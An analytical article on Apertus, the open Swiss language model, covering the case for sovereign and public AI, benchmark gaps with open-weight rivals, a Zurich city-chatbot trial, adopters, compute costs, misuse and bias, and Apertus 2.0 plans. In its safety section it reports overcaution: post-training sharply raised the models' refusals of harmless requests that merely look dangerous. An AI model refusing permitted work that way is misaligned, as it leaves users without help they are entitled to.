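The leaders of Apertus make stronger claims for it than Salathé, who values it mainly as a research tool. Schlag considers AI as important as electricity and communications networks, and argues that a country that leaves it to foreign companies gives up control of its data and of how its AI behaves. A model's operator sees all its users' queries, and its developer decides its values and what it refuses to do.

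Bosselut worries more about losing access. In Swissinfo's *Swiss AI is forging a different path from US and Chinese giants* (2026), he warns that the companies behind ChatGPT or Claude could cut Switzerland off overnight or pass all its data to the US government, and he sees the same danger in Chinese models. He argues that Switzerland needs a model like Apertus to have any say in how AI develops in the country. Jaggi stresses trust as a second benchmark alongside performance, and the team hopes to earn it through complete transparency.

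Schlag adds practical reasons. An organisation can run Apertus on its own machines and avoid being tied to one supplier. Swiss researchers can work on what matters to them, such as smaller languages, and open data lets other scientists reproduce the results. He also quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, "What I cannot create, I do not understand," and wants to train the next generation of engineers.

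Not all of these arguments require a Swiss model. A Swiss organisation can keep its queries private by running any model with downloadable weights on its own server. Building expertise and controlling the model's values are better reasons to train one in Switzerland.

Even then, control over values is incomplete. Alibaba's Qwen helped to judge answers for the first version of Apertus, and the team used a newer Qwen model for version 1.5. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) explain why in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, the technical report on version 1.5. In the last stage of training the small model, the team could use either Apertus itself or Qwen to criticise Apertus's answers. Self-criticism brought the model closer to the Swiss AI Charter, with a win rate of 73.2 per cent against 67.4 per cent when Qwen was the critic. But it lowered performance in mathematics by about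 3 per cent, so the team chose Qwen.

### Schneier's case for public AI

The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier support Apertus for a different reason. In *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026), they argue that many of the harms people blame on AI come from the business strategies of the companies that build it. They want public institutions to offer an alternative by training models on properly licensed data, running them on renewable energy and supplying them at cost, as a utility supplies water. They call Apertus the most advanced public AI model in the world.

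Sanders and Schneier are concerned about corporate power, so their argument would apply in the United States as much as in Switzerland. Apertus does not fully meet the standard they set. Public employees build it with public money, but the scientists have kept it largely independent of political institutions because they don't want to give up authority over it. Sanders and Schneier point out that citizens have less say over Apertus than they would expect to have over a public water or electricity company. The project respects opt-outs but seems unlikely to pay the people whose work it uses.

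Schlag said that the project is thinking about long-term maintenance, which brings academics few publications and little credit towards tenure. A new cooperative, the Swiss Public Inference Utility, is meant to work with the Swiss AI Initiative on maintenance.

### How good is it?

Schlag says in the EPFL AI Center's launch announcement that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". It is fairer to compare Apertus with open-weight models that an organisation could run on similar hardware. Xu and colleagues tested the large Apertus models against several of these, with thinking mode switched off. The scores below are percentages.

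| | Apertus 1.0 (70B) | Apertus 1.5 (70B) | Llama 3.3 (70B) | Qwen3.5 (27B) | Gemma 4 (31B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 87.6 | 89.5 | 90.5 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 90.2 | 88.0 | 90.9 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 27.8 | 52.9 | 59.9 | 74.9 | 78.7 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 85.0 | 96.2 | 92.0 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 28.1 | 32.1 | 58.5 | 61.8 | 72.1 |
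| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 74.2 | 74.3 | 77.8 |

Version 1.5 is much better than its predecessor, especially at mathematics and following instructions. It still trails Llama 3.3, a model of the same size that Meta released in 2024, on 17 of the 19 tests in the full comparison. Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, which are less than half its size, do better still on most tests. All three foreign models also score higher on this measure of knowledge about Switzerland. The project's website, Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science*, calls Apertus "competitive with top open models" of equivalent scale, which is hard to reconcile with these results for the large model.

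The small model has a better claim. It follows instructions better than the six other models of its class that the team tested, including Qwen3.5. It also comes closer to Qwen3.5 outside English, trailing by only two or three points on a group of multilingual and cultural tests, compared with 13 on general knowledge in English. Translation into Romansh has improved too, according to *Apertus übersetzt jetzt besser ins Romanische* (2026) by Lia Rumantscha, the umbrella organisation for the language, which says its own translation system contributed.

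Apertus was well behind the leading commercial models from the start, according to outside estimates. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, an AI company in Ticino, estimates that version 1.0 launched around two years behind the best American models. In *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026), he calls two years "enormous" in a field that advances every three months. Sanders and Schneier compared Apertus's scores on two common tests with those of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT of 2022.

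Some of Apertus's users attribute part of the gap to openness. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, a national research programme, told Ibrahim that a truly open developer has to do without some data, which makes its model less capable. But openness cannot explain the whole gap, because OLMo 3.1, a fully open model with 32 billion parameters from an American public-interest developer, does much better in mathematics. It scores 80 per cent in thinking mode on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, while the large Apertus 1.5 model scores 28 per cent. OLMo's developers may have had a freer choice of data, since Sanders and Schneier know of no other team that applies opt-outs as strictly as the Swiss one.

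The gap limits how much Apertus can help in an emergency. The US restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 came close to what Bosselut fears. A Swiss office that used Apertus for translation could have carried on, but a software company that had used Anthropic's models for programming would have found Apertus a poor replacement.

### A trial on questions about Zurich

Liip, a Zurich digital agency, runs ZüriCityGPT, a chatbot that answers questions about the city. It searches official city documents and passes the relevant extracts to a language model, which writes the answer. Liip offers one version with Apertus and another with an OpenAI model, now GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest in its family. Liip (2026) compared the two versions in *First impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model*.

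An automatic grader rated 40 per cent of Apertus 1.0's answers to real users as good, compared with 59 per cent of version 1.5's and 87 per cent of Luna's. Liip considers faithfulness, which measures how closely an answer sticks to the source documents, its most important criterion. Apertus's faithfulness score rose only from 0.53 to 0.56 between the two versions, while Luna scored 0.84.

When Liip put the same 25 user questions to both systems, the gap in overall quality almost disappeared, with scores of 4.92 and 5.08 on a six-point scale. The faithfulness scores remained far apart, at 0.59 and 0.83.

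Not all of the problems come from Apertus itself. Its version of the chatbot also uses a different search model, which sometimes ranks old statistics above current ones, and it receives half as much text from the documents. When asked who the mayor was, Apertus 1.0 named the previous mayor. Apertus 1.5 replied that the name wasn't in the information it had been given, which left the question unanswered but was safer than giving a wrong name.

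Liip gives Apertus less text to save money. An Apertus token from Infomaniak, a Swiss cloud company, costs about four times as much as a Luna token on Microsoft's cloud. So a Swiss public body that chose Apertus for its independence would pay more for answers that are, for now, less reliable. Josef Kruckenberg, who leads Liip's work on generative AI, told Ibrahim that the agency had not yet used Apertus in a client project.

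### Who uses Apertus?

By September 2026, people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and Swissinfo reported more than six million downloads at the end of October. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, told Ibrahim he knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred adapted versions.

The gap between millions of downloads and 70 deployments is not surprising, because one developer may download a model several times, try it briefly and stop using it, and automated systems can download the same files every time they start. Download counts can also understate use, since a single copy on a server may serve thousands of people. Lavrovsky's count is a better guide to adoption, but it includes only the deployments he has heard about and doesn't show how many people rely on them.

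The Italian-speaking canton of Ticino offers the clearest example of a use that suits the model, having decided to move its automatic translation of administrative documents to Apertus. The project announced the service in March 2026 on its website, Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*. The canton runs the service in-house, using a version fine-tuned, or trained further, for the task.

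The migration office benefits most. Its staff handle personal documents in many languages, where a mistranslation could harm someone's case and sending the text to an outside company could expose private information. With Apertus, the canton can translate these documents without a commercial provider. Damiano Binaghi, head of deep learning at Artificialy, told Ibrahim that the office's needs are "almost the perfect embodiment of the model's strengths". His company often prefers Apertus for clients' translations between Switzerland's national languages. Binaghi has an interest in the model's success and bases his view on internal tests, but one would expect Apertus to do well at translation anyway.

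Journalists at Bajour, a news site in Basel, run Apertus on their own hardware for similar reasons. They use it to prepare local political news for a daily newsletter and to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their positions.

Proton, a Geneva company best known for encrypted email, lets users of its AI assistant, Lumo, choose to share feedback with the Apertus team under a partnership announced in September 2026, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026). The team trained the first Apertus's behaviour without direct human feedback, and Lumo's users could point out failures that the team's tests miss. The users who volunteer may not be typical of the wider public.

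Outside Switzerland, the non-profit Current AI built a chatbot called Alpha Chat on Apertus. Current AI's chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, says the work took seven weeks because so many open components already existed. Petersen writes in *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* that Current AI and its partners operate the service. EPFL does not manage the chatbot or its users' data.

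Singapore's experience is more relevant to independence. AI Singapore began by training its own small models, called SEA-LION, for South-East Asian languages. It built later versions mostly by adapting open-weight models from Google and Alibaba. Sanders and Schneier see this as a sign of how hard it is for public agencies to balance cost and usefulness. AI Singapore has since adapted Apertus as well. Teo says he chose it because researchers sometimes need to know exactly what data went into a model.

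Apertus is a foreign model for Singapore, but the Swiss team cannot withdraw Singapore's copy, and Singapore can inspect the training data and train the model further. A small country can therefore get much of the benefit of a fully open model without building one, as long as someone else does. Joshua Tan of Public AI, a project that offers free access to Apertus, doubts that most countries have the capacity or interest to train a large model themselves.

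### Why not run a Chinese model?

A Swiss organisation could keep its data in-house by downloading Qwen or DeepSeek and running it on its own server in Switzerland. It would also get a stronger model than the Swiss one. Bosselut's warning about being cut off applies to Chinese online services, but not to weights already downloaded. The Chinese developer could refuse to publish its next model, but the old one would keep working.

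The best reply is that Alibaba keeps Qwen's training data secret and has already decided which subjects the model avoids. Users can change some of this with further training, but they may not know what needs changing. That could matter more to a court or a school than a few points on a mathematics test, though probably not to a company that wants help with programming.

In practice, developers usually combine Swiss and foreign models. Liip's Apertus chatbot uses a small Qwen model to search the city's documents, and the Apertus team uses Qwen to judge answers. Both can replace Qwen if Alibaba stops releasing new versions. Being able to switch is probably a more realistic goal than avoiding foreign technology altogether.

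### American chips and public computing time

Apertus also depends on American hardware. Alps runs on Nvidia chips, and CSCS works closely with Nvidia and HPE, another American company, to maintain it. A US export ban could prevent Switzerland from replacing or expanding the machine.

However, losing access to chips would hurt users over several years, while losing access to an online service, the dependence that Apertus removes, could hurt them overnight. The chips in Lugano would keep running for as long as CSCS could maintain them, and running a finished model takes much less hardware than training one. Liip reports in *6 ways to try out Switzerland's updated AI model* that people have run the small Apertus model on a laptop graphics chip with 8 gigabytes of memory.

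It does so by drawing some computing time and researchers away from other work. Schlag told Sanders and Schneier that the first version took perhaps 10 million GPU hours, including experiments, which is roughly a tenth of what Alps could deliver in a year. At commercial rates of $6 to $10 an hour, Sanders and Schneier value the computing at $36 million for the final training run alone and up to $100 million for everything. About 20 researchers also spent much of their time on the project for six months, and some 80 others contributed.

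Lavrovsky acknowledges debate about how Switzerland allocates this computing time. In the project's defence, the computing produced a reusable model, published methods and trained staff, and CSCS now offers Apertus 1.5 as a service to Swiss academics. It is difficult to judge whether this was worth more than the climate simulations or medical research that Alps could have run instead, because nobody has published a comparison.

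### Misuse, safety and bias

The team cannot take back the weights once it releases them. A company that discovers criminals using its closed model can block their accounts, but people who have downloaded Apertus can keep using it and can train away its refusals. In *Switzerland’s open AI model could help guard the web*, Ibrahim (2026) writes that open models can help defenders against faster and more autonomous cyberattacks, but that criminals can exploit the same abilities.

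The team tested for some of these dangers before releasing version 1.5. Its manual checks covered nine areas, including weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, child sexual abuse and harmful health advice. It also ran standard tests, on which the large model improved during the later stages of post-training. Its score rose from 65.7 to 80.5 per cent on BBQ, which checks whether a model relies on social stereotypes, and from 77.7 to 86.8 per cent on ToxiGen, which deals with hateful text about minorities. Xu and colleagues report that the same training also sharply increased how often the models refused harmless requests that look dangerous.

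These improvements protect ordinary users more than they restrain a determined attacker, who can start from the version without post-training. The stronger defence of the release is that Apertus adds little to what attackers can already get. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, the large model scores 55.9 per cent before post-training, compared with 70 per cent for Qwen3.5, which anyone can also download. This defence will weaken if later versions of Apertus catch up with other downloadable models.

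The team relies partly on the usage policy for version 1.5 and can contact people who sign up to it about updates. Swiss AI provides no output filter, so each operator has to decide what to block. The open licence also allows people to pass on copies, which makes the sign-up form easy to avoid.

Bias is a more everyday problem. In December 2025, Ibrahim reported in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* that the first version of Apertus, when tested, reproduced biases already present in large commercial systems, including biases about gender and ethnicity. This is to be expected of a model trained largely on text from the web. Publishing the training data can help researchers find where a bias came from, but it does not remove the bias.

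### The plan for Apertus 2.0

The team hopes to narrow the performance gap with an entirely new model. Schlag says Apertus 2.0 could be up to ten times larger than the first version, which would mean around 700 billion parameters. Its training would include text, images, speech and tables from the start. He promises stronger performance at the same running cost, presumably through a design that uses only part of the model for each token.

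Its release date has moved. Schlag promised it "later this year" in his slides, meaning 2026. Salathé gave the winter of 2026–27 in his talk to Swico. The most recent date is 2027, from the official roadmap that Ibrahim cited in September 2026.

Computing power may be the main constraint, because the team intends to train the new model on Alps too. If the model used all 700 billion parameters for every token and were trained on as much text as the first version, the final run would take about 60 million GPU hours. Sanders and Schneier put the Swiss AI Initiative's grant at ten million GPU hours a year, so the run would use six years of it. The EPFL AI Center puts the grant at over 20 million a year, but the run would still use nearly three years of it. The team will therefore need a much more efficient design or a larger share of the machine.
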